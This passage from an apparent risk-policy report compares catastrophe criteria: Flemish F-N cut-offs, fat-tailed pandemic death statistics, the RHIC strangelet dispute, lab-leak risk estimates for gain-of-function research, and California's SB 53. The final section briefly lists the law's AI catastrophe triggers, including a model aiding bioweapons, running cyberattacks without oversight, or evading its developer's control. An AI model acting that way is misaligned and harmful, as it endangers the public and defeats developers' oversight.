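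Schaerlaekens, who works for the Flemish government's environment department, uses the rules to defend the Flemish cut-off at 1,000 deaths. Critics object that the cut-off ignores probability, although the rest of the system is based on it. Companies also get no credit for safety measures that make the worst accident less likely but no smaller. Schaerlaekens replies that a realistic accident of that size is a catastrophe that planners can avoid. Choosing a safer location early often costs little, so a strict rule makes sense even where the absolute risk is low.

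That defence depends on deciding which accidents are realistic. Schaerlaekens acknowledges that this is difficult and wants officials to publish which scenarios the F-N curve includes and which it leaves out. This would help people challenge the choices, but would not tell officials which scenarios to leave out. Suggested levels of individual risk too small to matter range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ a year, according to a report on water projects that Schaerlaekens cites.

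If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. With eight billion people alive, dismissing such an event at an annual probability of 10⁻⁹ means ignoring eight expected deaths a year, while dismissing it at 10⁻⁴ means ignoring 800,000. With a cut-off between these values, such as 10⁻⁶, an extinction risk just above the cut-off takes priority over any number of ordinary deaths, while one just below it counts for nothing despite almost 8,000 expected deaths a year. No estimate of extinction risk is accurate enough to justify such a large difference in treatment.

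Risks dismissed as improbable also add up. If each of 1,400 sites had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 50 years would be about 7%. Ale insists that improbable events, such as an 11-metre tsunami hitting a nuclear power plant, are still possible, and compares rare disasters to a die with a very large number of faces.

Planners could instead dismiss a scenario only if nobody can describe a credible cause for it, no matter how low its calculated probability is. They could not dismiss an engineered pandemic, since pathogens spread and people have tried to use them as weapons. Rescher's second rule would then, like the Flemish cut-off, exclude any AI system that could contribute to one. But the same system might help scientists develop vaccines, so banning it could make a natural pandemic deadlier. Schaerlaekens stresses that a risk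 is unacceptable only relative to the alternatives. When every alternative includes a realistic catastrophe, the government cannot choose between them just by trying to avoid catastrophes, and has to compare how likely each one is and how many people it would kill.

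## What do expected deaths mean when a few pandemics do most of the killing?

Comparing possible accidents at a chemical plant by their expected deaths is simple arithmetic. For pandemics, most of the expected deaths may come from outbreaks larger than any on record, so analysts who accept the same historical data can produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Why the average can be infinite

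If deaths per outbreak follow a Pareto tail with an exponent α of 1, starting at 1,000 deaths (the smallest outbreak that counts, x_m in the formulas below), one outbreak in ten passes 10,000 deaths, one in a hundred passes 100,000, and one in a thousand passes a million. Because outbreaks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, each tenfold range adds the same amount to the average. Outbreaks with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths add about 2,300 deaths, those with 10,000 to 100,000 add another 2,300, and so on. The distribution has no upper limit, so these additions never stop and the average is infinite.

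With α at 1.5, each tenfold range adds about a third as much to the average as the range below it, and the average settles at 3,000 deaths. With α at 0.5, each range adds about three times as much as the one below, so the average grows without limit, even faster than at α = 1.

In reality the series has to stop at the world's population. Let M be the severity cap, and suppose an analyst counts every outbreak that would exceed M as killing exactly M people. For any α other than 1, the mean number of deaths per outbreak is then

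x_m + x_m^α (M^(1−α) − x_m^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

and for α = 1 it is

x_m (1 + ln(M/x_m)).

The sum is the same as for expected shortfall, except that it stops at M. Multiplying the mean by the number of outbreaks a year gives expected deaths a year. The table uses x_m = 1,000, and its last column assumes a cap of 8 billion.

| Tail exponent α | Mean deaths, M = 8 billion | Mean deaths, M = 800 million | Outbreaks above 100 million deaths | Their share of expected deaths |
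|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 32 million | 0.3% |
| 1 | 16,900 | 14,600 | 1 in 100,000 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5.66 million | 1.79 million | 1 in 316 | 94% |

At α = 1.5, the cap and the largest pandemics have little effect on expected deaths, but at α = 0.5, lowering the cap to a tenth of its value removes two-thirds of them. Half of all outbreaks at α = 0.5 kill fewer than 4,000 people, yet the mean is 5.66 million deaths because 0.3% of outbreaks cause 94% of the deaths. About half of the mean comes from the 1 outbreak in 2,800 that reaches the cap and kills everybody.

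Forecasters who think in growth rates can easily miss this. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that deaths can have a fat tail even when the growth rate of outbreaks has a thin one. With α at 0.5, an outbreak that has reached 1,000 deaths grows about sevenfold, to about 7,400, if its growth measured in factors of ten is average. The mean death toll is hundreds of times higher because a few outbreaks grow by five or six factors of ten.

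### Why past outbreaks give too low an average

Suppose outbreaks follow the distribution in the last row of the table and historians have recorded 72 of them. There is an 80% chance that none of the recorded outbreaks killed more than 100 million people. Such a record leaves out the events that cause 94% of expected deaths, and its average is typically no more than about 316,000 deaths per outbreak, an eighteenth of the true mean.

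The other records can give too high an average. A single outbreak that killed everyone would raise the average for 72 outbreaks to at least 111 million deaths. The high and low averages would balance out over many possible histories, but humanity has only one to learn from, and about nine in ten histories would give too low a figure. Nobody would survive to study a record that included human extinction, so the records that people can study would give too low a figure even on average.

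Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. Four events (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for 82% of the recorded deaths. Removing the Black Death alone would lower the average to 3.0 million.

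If the true mean were finite, the largest event's share of all deaths should shrink towards zero as events accumulate, but in their data it did not. They then transformed the death tolls with a formula that hardly changes tolls in the recorded range but maps a toll equal to the world's population to infinity. This let them fit a tail with no upper limit and convert the result back into death tolls no larger than the world's population. For the roughly 25 epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they estimated an α of about 0.62.

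For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the corrected mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million. This corrected mean is an expected shortfall at the 200,000-death level. For all 72 epidemics, the corrected mean was 7 million and the plain average was 4.9 million. The plain averages were about 30% too low, a much smaller error than in the invented example, presumably in part because the real record already includes the Black Death.

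The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the exponent α, and 25 events are too few to estimate it precisely. Values within two standard errors of the estimate run from about 0.4 to 1.7. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, the formula above then gives a mean of between about 490,000 and 190 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. The ends of that range fit the recorded average badly, but the range is still wide without them.

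### Is the tail really that fat?

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 events and found that a log-normal distribution explained them equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, so the probability of very large events eventually falls faster than under any Pareto tail. The fitted Pareto exponent α was 0.34 when the tail started at 33,000 deaths, 0.45 when it started at about 360,000, and above 1 for the very largest events. Log-normal data produce this kind of drift in α, which would stay roughly constant if the tail were truly Pareto.

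The plain average of recorded deaths may be far too low even if the fat-tail claim is wrong. The 18 recorded epidemics with more than a million deaths killed an average of 21 million people each. Corral's log-normal, which has a thinner tail but no cap on deaths, gives a mean of about 109 million for epidemics above the same threshold.

Corral also gives a reason to expect a fat tail. An outbreak stays small if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and may grow very large if each infects more than one. But a large outbreak also provokes lockdowns and other measures that push this average back towards one. In the simplest branching model of contagion, outbreak sizes have a Pareto tail with an α of 0.5 when the average is exactly one. Corral calls this model highly idealised, and superspreading, where a few people infect very many others, could raise α.

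A larger dataset supports a similar conclusion. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They found a tail exponent of 0.71 for intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The result held up when they randomly changed each recorded intensity by up to 50% in either direction.

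That exponent cannot be used directly in the formula for deaths. An epidemic that kills one person in a thousand every year for ten years has the same intensity as one that does so for a single year, but kills about ten times as many people. Marani and colleagues chose intensity partly because it has no upper bound, so they didn't have to assume a cap. Calculating expected deaths requires accounting for duration and assuming a cap.

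Marani and colleagues also let the frequency of epidemics change over time, since the number per year varied ninefold in their data. The recurrence time of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was about 91 years when that influenza struck and is about 400 years today. For an epidemic as intense as Covid-19, the recurrence time is 59 years, or a 1.7% chance each year.

Newer work replaces the historical record with simulation. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated the spread of influenza viruses, coronaviruses and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. They estimated an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics and 26,000 from haemorrhagic fevers. They call this a likely lower bound because they left out other pathogens. Part of the model is commercially confidential, so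 outsiders cannot fully check the assumptions behind its largest events.

They estimate the annual probability of an event with Covid-19's death toll at 2–3%, close to the 1.7% from four centuries of records, even though the two groups measured the event's size differently. Analysts seem to agree fairly well about pandemics of a size that people have lived through. There are far fewer data to constrain estimates for larger ones.

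In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity now has an average recurrence time of less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. That would add more than 300,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is an extrapolation, because killing half the world's population in a year would take an intensity almost 90 times that of the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event on record. No observation shows that the exponent of 0.71 holds at that intensity. If it does, such a pandemic is about 24 times rarer than a repeat of 1918, occurring roughly once in 10,000 years.

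### Where does the tail end?

Even if the exponent were known, the mean would still depend on how the distribution ends. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, fixed α at 0.62, capped deaths at a world population of 8 billion, and varied only the ending. If every outbreak above the cap is counted as killing everybody, as in the formula above, the mean for outbreaks with more than 200,000 deaths is about 30 million. Leaving those above the cap out gives 18 million. If the tail instead starts to fall off exponentially at around 800 million deaths, the mean is 6.6 million, and if it starts to do so at around 80 million, the mean is 2.7 million.

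The last figure is hard to reconcile with the record's average of 14 million. The other three are compatible with the record, though the largest is more than four times the smallest. Most of these distributions start to diverge only at around a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of containing one that large.

Corral doubts that the world's population is a sensible cap, because epidemics usually end long before they reach everyone. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation looks smooth but in effect piles up probability just below the cap, which is why it gives a higher mean than cutting the tail off. Corral concludes that calculating averages for such data is "pointless", since the result depends more on the chosen model than on the epidemics, and that risk analysts should use other measures.

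### Do past epidemics describe future ones?

The underlying data are poor. Most of Cirillo and Taleb's events come from a Wikipedia list. The only epidemic it contains between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death, but it has about one every two years since 2000. Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by deleting up to seven events at random and by altering every death toll by up to 20%, and α stayed below 1. But deleting events at random does not correct for a list that systematically leaves out smaller and older epidemics. In Spain alone, Corral found ten missing epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

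Gaps like these also distort the yearly total. Modern health agencies record many small outbreaks that medieval chroniclers would have missed, which raises the apparent frequency and should lower the average toll. Multiplying the corrected mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic by the rate for 1485–2000, about 0.1 epidemics a year, gives 700,000 expected deaths a year. Using the rate since 2000 gives 3.5 million, but that combines a modern frequency with an average that comes largely from ancient catastrophes.

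Population matters even more than the shape of the tail. The Black Death killed about 35% of the world's population, which would be 2.7 billion people today. If every toll in Cirillo and Taleb's table is scaled up in proportion to the world's population, the average rises from 4.9 million to about 85 million, and the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian account for four-fifths of the total. Cirillo and Taleb report that α stays below 1 with or without this scaling. Corral asks why the toll of a plague in Greece should depend on the population of the whole world, and why deaths should rise in strict proportion to it.

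Medicine, by contrast, lowers the risk. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, and all those after 1945, so their exponent describes pathogens that nobody could treat. Antibiotics would now stop most plague outbreaks. It is less clear whether modern medicine thins the far tail, because the worst pandemic may spread before a vaccine exists or while hospitals are failing. The exponent can also change over time. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models yearly influenza deaths with a capped Pareto distribution whose tail gradually thins after each pandemic.

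All these epidemics were natural, apart from any that began with an unrecognised accident. A natural strain that escaped from a laboratory might spread much as it would in a natural outbreak, though it would start in a place with many travellers. An attacker could choose a pathogen for its lethality and release it in several cities at once, or could fail to make it spread. The historical record cannot show how often each of these outcomes would happen.

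Expert opinion suggests that engineered pandemics have a heavier tail than natural ones. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction. The figures for engineered pandemics were 10% and 2%. These estimates imply that a pandemic that killed more than a billion people would have a 1% chance of causing extinction if it were natural and a 20% chance if it were engineered. On a Pareto tail, those ratios correspond to an α above 2 for natural pandemics and about 0.8 for engineered ones.

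These were quick guesses, and dividing one median by another is rough. Still, the guesses show how an analyst who borrowed an exponent from natural outbreaks could go wrong even with perfect historical data. Oddly, the exponents fitted to natural epidemics are closer to those implied by the participants' guesses for engineered epidemics than to those implied for natural ones.

### Can expected deaths still guide decisions?

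Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. We have to estimate how variable the future is from limited data, and averaging over the possible values of that variability turns a thin-tailed forecast into a fat-tailed one. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from losing a unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is then infinite, so under a cost-benefit analysis it would be worth giving up almost anything today to secure it. Weitzman could avoid the infinity by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer then depended heavily on the limit.

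William Nordhaus of Yale replied that the theorem needs both a sufficiently fat tail and harm that grows without bound. He considered the second assumption implausible because it implies that societies would pay unlimited sums to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which they do not. Robert Pindyck of MIT added that if the harm from each further loss is bounded, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

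Counting deaths avoids Weitzman's infinity, because the population is finite and nobody can die twice. Part of his argument still applies, because the severity cap plays the same role as his limit on the worst outcome, and the cap is much higher if future lives count. With α at 0.5, adding a trillion future lives to the toll of every outbreak that kills everyone raises the expected loss per outbreak from 5.66 million lives to about 359 million.

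Uncertainty about the tail also makes it fatter. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that α is 1.5, which means 3,000 expected deaths per outbreak, and gives a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The expected number of deaths is then about 568,000, and more than 99% of it comes from the value the analyst thinks unlikely. More evidence for α = 1.5 would lower the estimate only in proportion to the remaining doubt. At 99% confidence, the estimate would still be about 60,000, twenty times the figure for α = 1.5.

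Cirillo and Taleb conclude that governments should base precautions against pandemics on the largest plausible events rather than on expected averages. Dutch engineers took this approach when they used the statistics of extreme sea levels to decide how high to build dikes. But the cost-benefit studies behind the dikes also rely on expected damage, because a government that knows how high the water might rise still has to decide how much to spend on keeping it out.

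Economists still use expected losses for pandemics. In *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) used historical data from Marani and colleagues to estimate these losses at $800 billion a year, then calculated how much investment in preparedness would be worth. The abstract of their working paper, *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, gives a figure of over $700 billion. Without some such number, a finance minister choosing between vaccine factories and flood defences would have to guess.

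Some of these decisions do not depend on the tail. A safeguard that prevents half of all outbreaks, whatever their size, halves expected deaths at any α and any cap. Other decisions depend entirely on the tail, such as the choice between a programme that prevents every outbreak with fewer than a million deaths and one that prevents a tenth of those with more than 100 million. The first programme saves about 3,300 times as many lives as the second at α = 1.5, but the second saves about 17 times as many as the first at α = 0.5.

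A fixed limit on expected deaths, such as one a year, is more sensitive to α than either kind of comparison, because a regulator has to check the estimate itself against the limit. If an AI system caused one extra outbreak every million years on average, expected deaths would rise by 0.003 a year at α = 1.5 and by 5.7 a year at α = 0.5. The first figure is hundreds of times below the limit and the second is almost six times the limit, and data from 72 epidemics might not be enough to tell which value of α is right.

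## How were these criteria applied to colliders and pandemic research?

When the only outcome considered is the death of everyone, the tail exponent doesn't matter, and expected deaths are the probability of the disaster multiplied by the world's population. Physicists argued about that product around 2000, when some people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Epidemiologists and virologists had a similar dispute in 2014 over experiments with influenza viruses, but they also disagreed about the death toll.

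### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In 1999, before the experiments began, people started to worry that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle of exotic matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb the atoms around it and eventually shrink the planet to a ball about 100 metres in radius. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the dispute, the worry seems to have begun with a physicist who was trying to calm fears about black holes.

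Two groups of physicists looked for evidence in nature. The Moon has survived billions of years of collisions with heavy nuclei in cosmic rays. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated that, on their preferred assumptions, there have been about 10²² collisions in which a dangerous strangelet, if produced, would have destroyed the Moon. The chance of producing one is therefore probably below 1 in 10²² per collision. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of disaster over that period would be at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Less favourable assumptions gave weaker bounds. For gold nuclei at RHIC's own energy, the bound was a probability of 1, which places no limit on the risk.

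Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the survival of stars to bound the risk. Strangelets made in space would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae, which astronomers would have noticed. This put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ if a strangelet consumed its star very slowly. They called the result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

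Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Evidence and assumption | Bound on the chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths if the risk equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars, fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
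| Moon, gold nuclei at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which few people worry about. But Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, for instance through radiation. He guessed most people would accept at most ten deaths.

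The claim about 500 million years was also wrong. At the bound, RHIC would have a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of destroying the Earth each year, which adds up to a 63% chance over 500 million years. The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake, describing bounds as high as 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that the reviewers had ruled out near-certain destruction by a factor of 10,000 and mistaken this for a safety margin.

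### How small a chance is small enough?

Kent then looked for a limit that society already applied to another hazard. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted the yearly risk from a radioactive waste site brought below one in a million for the people most exposed to it. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. An accident that would kill all six billion people on Earth stays within that limit only if its yearly probability is below about 10⁻¹⁵. Kent also estimated that the Earth could support another 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are alive now, so counting future generations lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

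The bound from stars, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times higher than the first of these limits. However, Kent's result depends on how one reads the Board's rule. The rule limits the risk to individuals, but Kent turned it into a limit on an accident that kills five. Applied to individuals, it would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everybody, which is a billion times higher than the first limit.

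HSE's rules for chemical sites give different answers again. Its inspectors appear to have used a boundary of 0.075 expected deaths a year, which would allow a yearly chance of about 10⁻¹¹ of killing six billion people. The bound from stars is about 160 times higher than that, but 100,000 times lower than HSE's 2001 limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more. HSE wrote neither rule for human extinction, but a regulator who applied them would find the evidence from stars inadequate under the first and more than adequate under the second.

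Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered comparing the risk from colliders with the risk from asteroids. An asteroid large enough to cause human extinction has perhaps a 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ chance of hitting the Earth each year, so on this test an artificial risk below about 10⁻⁹ a year would be acceptable. Kent rejected the comparison, arguing that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

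### The physicists' replies

De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was right if he meant that the product does not predict how many people will die, and Kent makes the same point. The bounds give only the highest risk that the evidence from space cannot rule out, and the true risk may be zero.

Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for CERN's next collider, because nature provides fewer collisions at such high energies. Over ten years, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000, or more than six million expected deaths. The bound is this high because evidence is scarce, and it is no reason to think CERN's collider more dangerous than the earlier one. Dar and colleagues recommended further work before the collider ran.

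Jaffe and colleagues replied better in their revised review. They withdrew their reassuring comments about the bounds, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and relied on theory, arguing that a disaster would require several independent and well-supported arguments about strangelets all to be wrong. They also thought that some of the worst-case assumptions bent the laws of physics, and that anyone willing to do that could get around any bound.

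The question then becomes how far one can trust the theory. If the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year holds even when the theory is wrong, the chance that the theory is wrong would have to be below about 1 in 2 million to reach Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. Physicists may well be that confident, but they cannot show it by counting past mistakes. The two kinds of evidence also overlap, because the calculations about the Moon and stars depend on assumptions about how strangelets behave. Kent had already examined ways the bounds could fail in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000).

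RHIC went ahead. Kent understood that the US government had authorised it partly on the basis of the first review, and he knew of no attempt to obtain a new authorisation after the revision. He wanted scientists to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. He found only one earlier limit. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, which would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths at the time. Kent found no calculation that could have produced the three-in-a-million limit, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton had made it up.

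### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Analysts of pandemic research can start from a record of accidents at laboratories that study dangerous microbes, whereas there were none to draw on in the collider dispute. In 2012, two research groups published experiments with bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Supporters hoped that such work would improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared that a virus could escape or be used to make a weapon. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for similar experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it considered the risks.

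Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger as expected deaths per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory working for one year. They supported most research on dangerous pathogens and objected only to creating new ones that might cause a pandemic. Their estimate multiplies four factors:

- the chance that a worker becomes infected, about 0.2% per laboratory-year, based on four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years in American records
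- the chance that the infection spreads widely, 5% to 60%
- the share of the world's population that a pandemic would infect, 24% to 38%
- the share of infected people who would die, 1% to 60%

The first two factors give a chance of a pandemic between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 830 per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Multiplying the listed factors for a population of seven billion gives a slightly wider range, from about 1,700 to 1.9 million.

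At the low end of the range, a laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 10,000 years on average, which would meet HSE's 2001 limit. But its 2,000 expected deaths a year would be about 27,000 times HSE's apparent boundary for a chemical site.

The highest estimate is hundreds of times the lowest, mostly because of the death rate among infected people. The 60% rate comes from laboratory-confirmed bird flu cases reported to the World Health Organization. People with mild infections often go untested, so the true rate was unknown. A rate of 1% instead of 60% would reduce the highest estimate from about 1.9 million to about 32,000 without any change in laboratory safety.

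### A pandemic every 33 billion years?

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in the Netherlands had carried out one of the ferret experiments, rejected the estimate. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argued that records from ordinary laboratories were weak evidence about a laboratory with many additional precautions, and he adjusted both probabilities.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
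|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a laboratory-year | 2 × 10⁻³ | below 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 0.05 to 0.6 | below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chance of both in a laboratory-year | 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³ | below 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average interval | 830 to 10,000 years | more than 33 billion years |

Fouchier first reduced the infection rate by a factor of four, because none of the recorded infections involved a virus. He assumed another factor of ten for equipment, training and similar precautions, though he acknowledged that nobody had measured their effect. He then reduced the rate by a factor of about three for vaccinating the staff and five for prompt antiviral treatment. The rest of the reduction came from the number of people with access to his laboratory, which was ten, compared with an average of 34 in the American records.

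Fouchier's estimate of the chance that an infection would spread fell much further, by a factor of 20,000. He assumed that vaccinated and treated workers would shed a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would reduce their contacts from about 100 people to at most one, and that the virus would spread half as easily as a pandemic strain. He called the final probability "negligible" given that the Earth is only about five billion years old.

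The records support the first step less firmly than Fouchier suggests. He inferred from the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. But a true rate of 3 in 2,044, which is close to the one he wanted to replace, would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no infections. Kent found the same weakness in the lunar bounds, because the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk had been exactly at the bound.

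Multiplying the effects of the precautions also assumes that they fail independently. Antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If someone always does, the two measures reduce the risk 500-fold on Fouchier's figures. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the reduction is only about tenfold, and the final risk is about 50 times higher. Fouchier thought unnoticed exposures were unlikely, but the estimate of once in 33 billion years holds only if they are extremely rare.

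*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 recorded American laboratory infections passed to another person. None of them involved a virus, so they are weak evidence about how likely an infection with an airborne virus is to spread.

Even Fouchier's probability looks less negligible when multiplied by the worst death toll, since a 3 × 10⁻¹¹ chance per year of killing 1.6 billion people means about 0.05 expected deaths a year. For a chemical site, that would be just below HSE's upper boundary and about 90 times the level HSE treated as broadly acceptable. Fouchier would reject the comparison because he considered that death toll unrealistic and his own probabilities conservative.

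He also pointed out that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature. This resembles the asteroid argument, and Kent's objection applies here too. The natural risk matters if the research would reduce it, but then the calculation has to include that benefit. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) set a stricter condition based on the Nuremberg Code for medical research. The benefits had to outweigh the risk to human life and be unobtainable by safer means.

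### The assessment for the US government

During the funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident in this type of American research would cause a global pandemic. Gryphon separately estimated that laboratory outbreaks of unmodified influenza viruses could kill between 4 million and 80 million people.

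Expected deaths can be high even when the return period alone may suggest that there is plenty of time. Multiplying the low ends of the probability and death-toll ranges gives 80 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 80,000. These estimates are rough because the death tolls are for unmodified viruses, and a modified one might be more or less deadly. Whether the risk is tolerable also depends on the criterion. The lower probability would meet HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, and the higher one would be five times that limit, but even 80 expected deaths a year is about a thousand times HSE's apparent boundary for a site.

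Gryphon's range covers all such research in the United States, yet its upper end is slightly below Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure for a single laboratory. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's range because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of a pandemic of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or up to one every 125 years. Multiplying by four also assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones.

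Accident records can at least inform the first of these estimates. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked at Gryphon, later called for more basic research on laboratory safety (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017). There is less evidence for estimates of misuse, because they depend on who might want to cause a pandemic and whether they could obtain the virus or the knowledge to make it.

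The National Institutes of Health also commissioned an ethical analysis to accompany the assessment. In that analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) judges research on eight scales, including whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whether safer research would do as well, and whether the risks fall on people who will not benefit. Neither expected value nor the avoidance of catastrophe is the deciding rule. A study can do well on some scales and badly on others, so no single number separates acceptable research from unacceptable.

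Selgelid argues that policy should reflect citizens' values, how they weigh them, and their "risk-taking strategies". Suppose an experiment prevents 3,000 deaths a year on average but has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The pandemic risk amounts to 2,000 expected deaths a year, so a public that cares only about averages would approve the experiment, while one willing to give up almost any benefit to avoid a pandemic would reject it.

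Selgelid says that more important research can justify accepting risks that may prove unmanageable, and so does not give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. This is more flexible than Rescher's rules, but officials would have to find out what the public wants, and survey answers about rare disasters can change with the wording of the question.

### What policy followed?

The United States ended the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of individual projects. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the new framework as covering pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", and whose transmissibility or virulence researchers had increased. The framework set no threshold for the probability of a pandemic or the expected number of deaths. Reviewers had to judge whether the benefits of each project justified its risks.

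*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommends that the government publish its reviews before experiments begin and require approval from senior officials. It also calls for a common international approach, since a pandemic that started in one country would spread to others.

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order covers certain kinds of research that could have significant consequences for society, but sets no limit on the probability of those consequences or on expected deaths.

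## Which harm measures do AI laws, companies and risk models use?

California's and New York's AI laws go a little further than American policy on pathogen research. They define a catastrophe by the number of people it kills or injures, but set no limit on how likely one may be. Most AI companies specify neither a casualty threshold nor a maximum probability. Risk modelers calculate averages and some probabilities, but have no official limit to compare them with.

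### Fifty people in California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most capable models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Under the Act, these count only if the harm could reach one of those thresholds, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as catastrophes in their own right.

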